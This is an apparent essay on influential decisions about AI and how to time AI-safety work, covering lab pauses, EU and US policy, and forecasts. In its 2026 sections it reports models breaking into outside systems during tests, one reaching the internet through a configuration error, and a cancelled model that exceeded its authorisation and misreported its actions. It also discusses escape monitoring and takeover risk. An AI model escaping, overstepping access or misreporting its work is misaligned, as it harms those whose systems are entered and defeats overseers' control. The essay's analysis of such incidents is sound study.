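Eleven founders announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. The announcement said it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it badly. In May of that year, Altman had written to Musk, in an email later made public in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

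OpenAI's founders don't seem to have expected to create so many more competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. The founders also meant to publish their research and to work without needing to make a profit. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, and when it released GPT-4 in 2023 it said almost nothing about how it had built the model. The organisation survived, but its leaders reversed much of the original plan. Google would probably have built powerful language models without OpenAI, since its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current models, in 2017. It's much less clear that Google would have sold them to the public as early.

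OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and its staff expected modest interest. Two months later, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users, and Google's managers had declared a "code red". OpenAI could not have undone these effects by withdrawing ChatGPT. By the end of March 2023, Google and Anthropic had released their own chatbots.

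Other companies had come close to releasing something similar first. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, two weeks before ChatGPT and took down the public demo three days later, after complaints about its false answers. Another company would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two, though Galactica's reception suggests success wasn't guaranteed.

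A year later, on 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal authority to do this but much less leverage than they thought. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

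Nobody else could have made this decision, and none of the other eight was undone so quickly. It may still have had a lasting effect, because everyone involved learned that a non-profit board couldn't easily remove a chief executive whom staff and investors wanted to keep. If the directors had succeeded, or had never tried, people might have gone on relying on the board as a safeguard.

### Chip exports and a California veto

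On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A fairly small group of officials made the decision without a vote in Congress. Their goal was clear, since Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said three weeks earlier that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. They were less successful at predicting how companies would respond. Nvidia soon designed a chip for China that stayed just inside the limits, and the department tightened the rule a year later.

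The next administration loosened it in steps. The administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Under a January 2026 rule, officials would review such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default, while Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits.

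Loosening a rule doesn't undo the effects it has already had. A Chinese company that couldn't buy enough chips in 2023 can't go back and train its 2023 models on more of them. Whether this matters in the long run depends on whether small leads last, which is disputed. No other country could easily have imposed controls with the same reach, because American companies design the leading chips. A later American president might have imposed them, since both parties supported the policy, but China could have stocked up on chips in the meantime.

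One person, Governor Gavin Newsom, decided whether California's SB 1047 would become law. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and he vetoed it on 29 September. It would have required companies that spent over $100 million on training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

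Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no shutdown requirement, so legislators recovered only part of what they had lost. The veto could still turn out to be important if a disaster happens that the stricter law would have prevented. It is also hard to say what another governor would have done, because both houses had passed the vetoed bill by wide margins, but many technology companies and several prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it.

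### A dropped pledge, and pauses without one

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. The third version of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when such a promise is hardest to keep.

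Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months. An observer in 2023 might reasonably have counted it among the most important decisions about AI, but the company's leaders withdrew it before it had stopped a major training run, so an early commitment need not bind even the people who made it. The policy may have a more lasting influence through OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which later published similar safety frameworks. Anthropic's retreat was not unusual, since OpenAI had revised its framework in April 2025 to let itself relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

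Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier environments (sets of tasks and tools) that its models practised on in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, with new software to detect models that tried to escape.

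OpenAI went somewhat further, halting reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations had continued.

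A longer list of tests didn't prevent another incident. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could still believe that training was paused.

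OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model had fallen short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. The same article reports that OpenAI launched the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, which was between two and a half and seven weeks after the cancelled model was due.

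These pauses are good evidence that developers can still change course. Nobody forced either company to stop, and OpenAI says the new security standards came at great cost and delayed its research. But the pauses were short and partial. METR recently estimated that the length of task AI can do doubles every 89 days. At that rate, even a complete two-week halt would leave that length only about 10% below where it would otherwise have been. The safeguards may matter more than the lost time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and the company could keep the monitoring for years or drop it when competition gets fiercer.

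Asking whether someone else would have done the same works differently for a pause, because a rival's pause can't replace OpenAI's own. Two companies did pause within weeks of each other, which suggests that the incidents would have pushed other cautious developers to pause too. Anthropic distinguishes a company's decisions to put safety before speed from arrangements that slow the whole field. It wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible, but none existed by early December.

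### Brussels and Washington in late 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Many more people had a say in this than in any of the other decisions. The European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the member states' governments then adopted it.

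Legislators changed part of the EU AI Act before it fully applied, postponing its main rules for high-risk uses of AI. The change did not affect the Act's powers over general-purpose models (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission used its new powers under the EU AI Act within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

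In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, by 4 December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

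The legislators had partly foreseen this use of the law. They wanted developers of powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they exempted some research, and these incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If the companies dispute this, a court may have to decide how far the 2024 law applies to laboratory testing.

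The American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories promise four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties, and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or specify exactly what they must test.

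The accord has since become a little more definite. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Separately, Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days after its creation on 4 October, which would be 1 February.

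Another administration would probably have sought something similar, and the Biden White House already had. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments there. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release. Three years later, companies were again promising outside checks, so the earlier promises evidently hadn't settled the matter.

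### The answers side by side

| Decision | How many decided | Did they foresee the main effect? | Reversed by early December 2026? | Would someone else soon have done the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Eleven founders and a few funders | Partly: they expected powerful AI, but apparently not the extra competition | No, but its leaders abandoned much of the original plan | Probably for the technology, less clearly for the products |
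| US chip export controls, 2022 | A small group of officials | Mostly, though not how companies would adapt | Partly, in 2025 and 2026 | No other country, but perhaps a later president |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | A few executives | No | No | Probably, within a year or two |
| Dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, 2023 | Four directors | No | Yes, within five days | No |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | One governor | The immediate effect only | Partly, by a weaker law a year later | Unclear |
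| Anthropic's dropped pledge, 2026 | The company's leaders | Too early to tell | No, though it paused some work anyway | Yes: OpenAI had already added a similar exception |
| Pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Leaders of two companies | Yes, for the short delay | Mostly, within weeks | Two companies paused separately |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, 2026 | Hundreds of legislators and 27 governments | Partly | No | Not with the same powers |
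| White House accord, 2026 | The president and six companies | Too early to tell | No | Probably, since an earlier administration had |

Small groups made most of these decisions, and they usually understood the immediate effects much better than the later ones. How easily people could reverse a decision seems to depend on how others had responded to it. Anthropic's leaders could change their own policy, and OpenAI could restart its own training, but nobody could undo the release of ChatGPT once rivals had reorganised around it. The EU's powers, however, have survived because a large number of people would have to agree to remove them.

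But nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule. Famous decisions tend to be dramatic and made by a few identifiable people, so a list like this will make importance look more concentrated than it is. For example, Anthropic says its human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the July incidents. Together, the reviewers' choices may have mattered more than some of the decisions on a list of historic ones, though none of them would appear there.

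The count also depends on how one divides events. The 2026 pauses take up one row but involved at least four decisions, and listing them separately would make reversals look more common.

Hindsight also affects the answers. ChatGPT's success now looks predictable, although OpenAI's staff didn't predict it, and people who explain their past decisions have reasons to make themselves look far-sighted or blameless. More seriously, none of the decisions' long-run effects are known. The oldest decision in the table is eleven years old and the newest about two months, so "no" in the column on reversals means only that the decision hasn't been reversed yet.

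### Which of the four views the cases fit

The view that decisions are spread out or come in clusters fits the dates best. Three of the nine decisions fall between October 2022 and November 2023, and another three between July and September 2026. The 2026 cluster is partly a coincidence, because legislators had set the start date of the EU's powers two years earlier. People also had chances to revise their decisions, as with the chip controls and SB 53. Their revisions weren't always improvements, though, so the cases are stronger evidence that later decisions can change earlier ones than that they will correct them.

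The founding of OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT best support the view that the key decisions are in the past. Both set off competition that nobody has been able to stop and that helps to explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge. But if Google or another company would soon have done much the same, these decisions mainly changed the timing and which companies lead. The pauses count against the strongest version of this view, since two leading developers did stop work they considered valuable. A pessimist could answer that a partial halt of a few weeks is the kind of small adjustment that remains possible when the main course is settled.

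Someone who expects one short decisive period can point out that few people made most of these choices, often in a hurry and with incomplete information. The September pause resembles the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, although OpenAI stopped, added safeguards and resumed, which falls somewhere between the scenario's two options. The short-period view implies that all nine decisions will look minor beside those to come, so no list of past decisions can refute it. The list can only show what sort of people might make the choice and how well such people have predicted the results of earlier decisions.

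The two most recent government actions are the most interesting for the view that the largest decisions come later, because they mostly leave later decisions to other people. How much the EU's powers matter depends on whether the Commission ever uses them to keep a dangerous model off the market. The accord's value depends on what the auditors find and whether a board would stop a profitable project because of it. Both cases suggest that important decisions remain to be made in the next few months and years, but they don't show whether the most important ones are centuries away.

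## Deciding when to act while the distribution is unknown

OpenAI could easily have held ChatGPT back, but by the time its effects were clear, nobody could undo them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. Once they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing policies that are easy to correct, since some will turn out to be mistakes.

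People who want to influence AI face the same dilemma when they plan their own work, and how long they should wait depends partly on the kind of work they do.

### Work to do early and work to leave

Research on a distant danger can easily be wasted. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. The further off something is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help. Someone might spend ten years trying to make AI safer and then learn that they had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. A researcher in 2014 who designed safety techniques for particular AI systems would have been guessing, because the transformer was not introduced until 2017.

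Ord gives four reasons to do some work early all the same:

- *Course setting*: if people are heading in the wrong direction, the sooner they find out, the less effort they waste.
- *Self-improvement*: someone who gains a skill early has more years in which to use it.
- *Growth*: money earns returns, and people who join a cause recruit others.
- *Serial depth*: some tasks have stages that must follow one another, as a builder can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth.

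He thought it plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times the value. He therefore advised people to concentrate on growth and direction for about a decade, then do more research on specific risks. Some early research would still be worthwhile, for example to check whether a risk was real or to make the subject respectable among academics.

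That decade is over, and forecasters now expect AI sooner. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance by 2040, which left about 25 years for growth. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years but only 1.7 times as large in three. By Ord's reasoning, someone who expects the important decisions before 2030 should now mostly do direct work. Serial depth is harder to apply, and Ord was least certain about it. If a line of safety research needs five year-long stages in sequence, hiring twice as many people in the last year won't help, but the business examples he had found needed only a couple of years' head start.

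### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted most of this but thought it left out a reason to do direct work immediately. If AI arrives early, only the people already around can work on making it safe, so each of them makes a larger difference than if it arrives late, when many others will have had time to contribute.

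He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. Since nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one extra year is inversely proportional to the total. The value of work on the early scenario, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios, for which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates. The medians were:

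- 0.22 for how likely the early scenario was compared with the later one.
- 1.5 for how relevant present work would be to the early scenario compared with the later one.
- 10 for how much total work the later problem would get compared with the early one.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work was worth about three times as much when aimed at the scenario that was about a fifth as likely.

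A second model assumed that work already done on a problem attracts more work at a steady exponential rate. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, and the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the later scenario. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and concluded, weakly, that people should pay more attention to early arrival. The conclusion can't be stronger because the individual estimates varied so much. In the first model, everyone's lowest numbers give 0.12 and everyone's highest give 153.

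He also suspected that embarrassment kept people from working on the early scenario. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, then in most of the other 99% of cases people will look back and think the chance was obviously zero. Few researchers want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look foolish afterwards.

This is less of a problem in 2026, when executives of leading companies talk openly about transformative AI arriving within a few years. The first model also implies that early scenarios become less urgent as more people prepare for them, so the argument for prioritizing them was probably strongest when hardly anyone believed it. If the later problem will get only three times as much work as the early one, instead of ten times, the result falls from 3.3 to about 1.

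### Should a student take a two-year degree?

In June 2026, Trevor Levin, who works on grants for American AI policy at Coefficient Giving, applied this sort of reasoning to a career choice. In *Timelines to what?*, he proposes that people ask when the most important decisions will be made, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability, and weight each period by how much they could affect its decisions. He calls the result the DIAL distribution ("Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage").

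His example is a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The student does no policy work during those two years, is 40% more effective afterwards, and gets no benefit from the degree after 2036. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033 and nothing after that counted, taking the degree and starting work at once would be equally good. Starting at once would give seven years of work at the ordinary rate, and taking the degree would give five years at 1.4 times that rate, which is equivalent to seven ordinary years.

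Levin then replaces the single date with an informal estimate that Ryan Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation. It puts 15% of the importance of decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Levin reports that Greenblatt's forecasts for AI itself are earlier, with a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. The gap makes sense if people keep making important decisions about AI for years after AI research is automated.

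With these shares, taking the degree is slightly better. A student who starts work at once covers 60 points of importance by 2036, while one who takes the degree covers only the last 45 of those but is 40% more effective, which comes to 63. Levin then adjusts for leverage, giving early worlds a weight of 3 because fewer people are working on them and it is easier to see which companies and governments will matter. He gives the middle periods a weight of 1 and the last one ⅓. The final column of the table shows the results with much smaller differences between the weights.

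| Period | Share of importance | Levin's weight | Share after weighting | Share with weights of 1.5, 1, 1 and ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% | 28% |

Under Levin's weights, the degree scores lower than the alternative, by 61 points to 87. The early peak comes entirely from the weights, since the period before 2029 has the smallest share of importance before they are applied. With the milder weights, the distribution is nearly flat, but the degree still scores lower, by 67 to 72. Levin says his numbers may well be "totally wrong". He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in his employer's 2024 survey.

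The decision is even more sensitive than the distribution. The degree stops being worthwhile once leverage before 2029 exceeds 1.2 times its level in the following eight years. It would also stop being worthwhile, even without leverage weights, if the share of importance before 2029 were 18% instead of 15% and the other shares fell in proportion. A change of that size is quite possible, because Greenblatt gave his estimate before METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

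### Early worlds and early years

One problem is that Levin's reasons for the weights concern worlds in which AI arrives early, but he multiplies the weights by shares of importance for calendar years. A world in which AI arrives in 2028 still has decisions to make in 2031, and the reasons for high leverage in that world apply to many of those decisions too. A law passed in 2027 may matter a great deal even if AI doesn't arrive until 2040, but in that world plenty of other people would have time to fix it.

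Applying the weights to worlds requires dividing each period's importance among those worlds. The split below is invented, but it keeps the four periods' totals at 15, 25, 20 and 40 points.

| When AI arrives | Weight | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2029–2036 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| After 2036 | ⅓ | 2 | 2 | 5 | 21 |
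| Share after weighting | | 24% | 34% | 17% | 25% |

The weights are as extreme as Levin's, but the peak moves to 2029–2032 and is much lower. The degree scores only slightly lower, 71 to 75, so the student's own circumstances should probably decide it. The answer depends on the split, and someone who thinks that nearly everything in an early world is settled before 2029 would get a peak similar to Levin's.

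The calculation also assumes that people affect only decisions made while they are working. A policy adviser who drafts a bill in 2027 may influence what a government does in 2031, which makes early work more valuable than the table suggests. On the other hand, Levin points out in a footnote that a degree is a fairly flexible investment, because it remains useful if nothing decisive happens before 2029, whereas researchers whose work is aimed at the 2040s have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

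### Reducing takeover risk and improving what comes after

A single set of leverage weights may be too simple, because some kinds of work have more effect if AI arrives late. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill argue this in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from Forethought (January 2026). They compare worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

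The value of lowering the risk of an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Similarly, the value of improving that future in other ways, such as by preventing a coup that relies on AI, must be multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens. Arguments for concentrating on the early arrival of transformative AI usually consider only how much people could reduce takeover risk.

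Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. They assumed that nearly all possible value lies in futures close to the best, and that reaching such a future requires avoiding several failures. Each probability in the table assumes success in the rows above it.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
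| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

(The products here come from multiplying the rows. The note itself gives 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 figure, which doesn't match her four estimates, but 2035 comes out best either way.)

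The two differ by a factor of four or five in how good they expect the future to be, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about the values of people in power. But only the comparison between years matters for leverage, and they roughly agree that the future is worth 30 to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027. Early arrival leaves institutions little time to react, which makes a seizure of power more likely. They think China would be much more likely to lead by 2045, and they expect power to be more concentrated if it does. They warn that they might have ranked the years differently on another day.

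A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world for the early scenario to offer more leverage. According to the note, this is plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately, but less so for funders. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in two years because there are too few trained people. With more time, funders could pay for new organisations, and perhaps eventually for large numbers of AI workers. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight more years of growth at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

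For work on improving the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively favours late arrival, because people are more likely to have avoided a takeover by then. It is unsure whether such work would also achieve more, since people would understand the problems better but probably have less influence. Many people who worry about AI risk now work at the leading companies or know people who do, but those running a government project, or a Chinese one, might never listen to them.

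If Levin's weight of 3 measures only how much people can reduce takeover risk, Taylor and MacAskill's estimates would cut it to about 2, still well above the 1.2 at which the degree stops being worthwhile. But a student who wants to work on, say, the rights of digital minds might reasonably use weights that rise over time. Reversing Levin's weights, to ⅓, 1, 1 and 3, would put 71% of the distribution after 2036. Even people with the same skills and contacts may not share a single leverage-weighted distribution, because the weights also depend on what they want to achieve.

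People deciding when to act also have to weight their leverage in each world by how likely that world is. On Taylor's figures, someone who could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 world and one in the 2035 world would have about 1.5 times as much leverage in the 2027 world. If the 2035 world were twice as likely, they should still plan for 2035.

### When a higher risk is a reason to look elsewhere

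In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney lists four reasons to act as if AI will come soon and five to act as if it will come later. Several repeat the points about neglect, predictability and growth. One of the others is that someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may have better prospects under a later president. Another is that many people in AI safety are young and will be more senior if AI takes longer.

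Which scenarios to concentrate on depends partly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. People who think the overall risk is low may expect most of it to come from AI arriving unusually early, when nobody is ready, so they should concentrate on early arrival. People who think disaster is very likely may expect to survive only if AI takes a long time. They should concentrate on the long scenarios, because effort is unlikely to prevent disaster in the shorter ones.

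Both conclusions follow if the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, so that effort has the most effect when the odds are about even. The effect of a little extra effort is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of disaster. If that chance is 50% with early arrival and 5% with late arrival, effort does about five times as much good in the early case. If it is 99% with early arrival and 50% with late arrival, effort does about 25 times as much good in the late case. People who agree that early arrival is far more dangerous could therefore still differ on whether to prepare for it.

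Delaney also thinks it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round. Someone who prepared for 2028 can make a new plan if nothing dramatic has happened by 2029, but if something has, someone who spent those years on a ten-year project can't get them back. This is a good argument for most kinds of work, but it fails for projects such as building a community, which can't be rushed at the end.

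He leans towards planning for the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived (the 30th percentile of one's forecast). On Greenblatt's numbers, that would be around the end of 2028 or early 2029. He calls this a simplification, and says people at AI companies should plan for earlier dates than high-school students, even if they all share one forecast. A reader suggested also rating specific projects against each possible date. A project that scored well on all of them would be a safe choice for anyone who is very unsure about the timing.

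### Planning for a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), written twelve years after his first essay on the subject, Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, but his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He thinks informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and that most forecasters' own distributions are already very wide.

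Ord warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to choose whichever date is convenient. He compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to go away is no better, because it will probably last until the events happen, when only crude responses are left.

He wants governments, academics and civil society to do much more to prepare for early arrival. He has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI risk, who may be betting on an early date instead of just insuring against it. For example, he used to think it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's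 best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, he guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI's arrival. He accepts that direct work may be worth more now because few people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

A longer wait also changes which plans make sense. By 2035 the leading companies, the main technology and the American president may all be different, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advises people to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs a company or government. He also advises them to avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years. Cotton-Barratt had the same worry in 2015.

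Refining the forecast may not be worth much time. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, a modelling exercise about funding, reports that small changes in someone's confidence in short or medium timelines have relatively little effect on the best schedule. In Levin's example, moving three points of importance reverses the answer because a student either enrols or doesn't, whereas a funder can spend slightly more this year and slightly less next year. But when a choice like the student's is that close, the two options are nearly equal in value, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

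### Recognising crunch time from inside

All these calculations would be easier if people could tell when crunch time had begun. Hadshar, who had found little work on its signs, thought people might stay unsure throughout whether they were in it. She pointed to secrecy at AI companies, and suggested that people may also have incentives not to see what is happening and that AI systems themselves may be doing things that make events hard to follow.

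Cotra discussed possible signs in her 80,000 Hours interview. Benchmark scores are the easiest to publish but the least informative, because models eventually reach the top of every test and researchers then write a harder one. Even a perfect score on all the current tests wouldn't have convinced her that a system was dangerous. She would learn more from how much authority a company gives its AI systems, because having people review and approve everything limits how fast progress can go. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, which she called a "very late" signal.

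The lateness matters because checking also takes time. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic's pace is close to what Cotra, who Wiblin notes has since joined METR, had in mind. The shortest gap she mentioned between AI automating AI research and radical superintelligence was six months, and an eleven-week assessment would take up more than 40% of it.

To get information sooner, Cotra suggested that companies publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they were releasing a product, so that nobody could keep a much stronger model secret for long. They could also report their worst cases of models lying or hiding what they had done. Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, since fast progress attracts imitators and slow progress worries investors. An outside body could publish combined figures, but with so few leading companies, people might guess which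 figures belonged to whom.

Even good indicators might not make it suddenly clear that crunch time has begun. For someone's probability that it has begun to jump from 5% to 65%, as in one of Hadshar's examples, the evidence must have a Bayes factor of about 35. If each sign is only twice as likely during crunch time as before it, that takes about five independent signs. Signs of fast AI progress are seldom independent, since one new model can simultaneously raise test scores, staff productivity and the share of code that AI writes.

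An individual may not need that much certainty. Suppose that switching to direct work too early loses 1 unit of value, and failing to switch during crunch time loses 9. Switching is then worthwhile once the probability of being in crunch time passes 10%. Someone whose probability stayed at 48% indefinitely, as in Hadshar's other example, should have switched long before, even though they would never find out whether they had been right.

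Governments and companies have a harder problem, because a disruptive response such as a pause usually requires many people to agree that it is time to act. Cotra doubted that a government office with ten or even fifty staff could interpret the evidence quickly enough and persuade everyone else. She pictured a public argument like the one in 2024 that ended with Joe Biden leaving the presidential race, after a poor debate performance that everyone had been able to watch. A few well-connected people can get a warning through rumours at parties in San Francisco, but those rumours won't change policy in London or Brussels.

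Hadshar suggested that organisations keep plans "in drawers" for particular events. A government could decide in advance what it would do if a company reported that AI had doubled its pace of research, or if a model escaped during testing, without first agreeing on whether crunch time was near. Such a plan would be useful in both a sudden crisis and a slow one. But it would work only if the government learned of the event, and a company that kept its research pace secret could have doubled it months before the government found out.
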